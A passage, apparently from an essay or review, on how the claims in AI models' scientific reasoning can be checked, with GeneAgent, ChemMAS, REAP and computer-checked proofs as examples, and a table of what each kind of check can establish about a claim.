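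GeneAgent produced 15,903 claims across 1,106 gene sets. Of the claims it could check, it found support for 84%, partial support for 1% and evidence against 8%, and it was undecided on the other 7%. Human reviewers judged 92% of its decisions on a sample of 132 claims to be correct. If the same 8% error rate held for all the claims it checked, the number of wrong decisions would be about the same as the number of claims it refuted. Unlike the software that checks Chem-R, GeneAgent uses a language model to judge whether the evidence supports a claim.

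The checking improved the results somewhat. On the largest collection, the average similarity between GeneAgent's names and the standard ones was 0.705 out of 1, compared with 0.689 for GPT-4 without checking. Across all the collections, the number of names with a similarity above 0.9 rose from 104 to 170. The researchers blocked access to databases that would have revealed the answers.

GeneAgent sometimes rejected a correct name because its databases had gaps, or accepted a wrong one after consulting an unsuitable database. In a study of mouse melanoma cells, it described one gene set as "cytosolic ribosome", although the set also included genes for the separate ribosomes inside mitochondria. Checking individual claims may not reveal that a description fits only some of the genes in a set.

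Yang and colleagues built ChemMAS to recommend catalysts, solvents and reagents. The system identifies functional groups, balances the equation, works out likely by-products and searches for similar reactions. Several copies of the model then compare the candidates and vote. Each surviving proposal comes with a description of the chemistry, a set of checks, past reactions as evidence and a short argument.

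Yang and colleagues require the checks to pass, the evidence to be similar enough to the proposed reaction, and the argument to be coherent. The checks are the strongest of the three requirements, because software can count atoms or detect that a reaction producing hydrochloric acid needs a base to neutralise it. A similar past reaction is weaker evidence, since a small change to a molecule can make the same conditions fail.

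When Yang and colleagues removed the information about functional groups from ChemMAS, the similarity of its first-choice catalysts to the recorded ones fell from 78.1% to 66.7%. The system therefore uses this information, whereas the group names in Chem-R's chains have little effect on its answers. But the score only measures similarity to past records, not how well the proposed conditions would work in a laboratory or whether the accompanying argument explains why they would work.

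Another way to use outside knowledge is to supply it before the model answers. *REAP* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) retrieves chemical facts and similar examples to guide a general model. This may prevent some errors, but it does not check what the model then writes.

### What these tools cannot test

What a check can establish depends on the claim:

| Claim in a chain | Possible check | What it can establish |
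|---|---|---|
| Aspirin contains a carboxylic acid | Search the structure | Whether the claim is true |
| The equation balances | Count the atoms | Whether the claim is true |
| These genes take part in cell division | Search databases | Whether the databases record it |
| This solvent suits the reaction | Search for similar reactions | Whether it has worked in similar cases |
| The reaction goes through a certain intermediate | Run experiments | Whether the results fit the claim |
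| The amide led the model to choose this solvent | Change the amide in the question | Whether it affected the choice |

No chemistry database can test the last claim, because it is about the model. The third is a particular problem for research, because a database cannot support a discovery that nobody has recorded. A system that deletes every unsupported claim would delete new ideas along with invented facts. It is more useful to mark such claims as unsupported and let the scientist decide whether they are worth testing.

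Warnings also help only if people act on them. The scientists who used PaperTrail could see unsupported claims and omissions, but they kept as much of the model's draft as they did with ordinary links.

### Computer-checked proof

In mathematics, software can check an entire argument. Someone writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker tests whether each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and the earlier steps. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, one can write the numbers as $2a$ and $2b$ and then

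$$2a + 2b = 2(a + b).$$

A proof checker tests each step of a formal proof, regardless of whether the model derived the proof carefully, remembered it from a textbook or produced it after a thousand failed guesses. If every step passes, the theorem holds, even if the model's reasoning chain is full of false statements. The chain's faithfulness therefore doesn't affect whether the proof is correct.

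Mathematicians still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended, because a proof checker can accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. A faithful chain could also help them predict which problems the model would solve next.

Some claims in chemistry are close to this ideal. For example, we can tell that aspirin contains a carboxylic acid from its structure and the definition of the group. But chemists had to measure whether that group gives up a proton in water, and how readily. The yield of a reaction is even harder to predict, because it depends on temperature, impurities and other details that may be missing from the written procedure. Physics provides equations for the behaviour of molecules, but for most reactions in solution chemists can solve them only approximately, and need experiments to check whether the approximations are good enough.

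An experiment can take days or months, and usually tests the conclusion rather than the argument for it. If a proposed catalyst gives a high yield, this shows that it works under those conditions, but the mechanism described in the reasoning chain may still be wrong. To test the mechanism, the chemist might replace one atom with a heavier form of the same element and see where it ends up in the product. The proposed mechanism is wrong if the atom ends up somewhere it doesn't predict, but a match doesn't prove it right, because a different mechanism could have put the atom in the same place.
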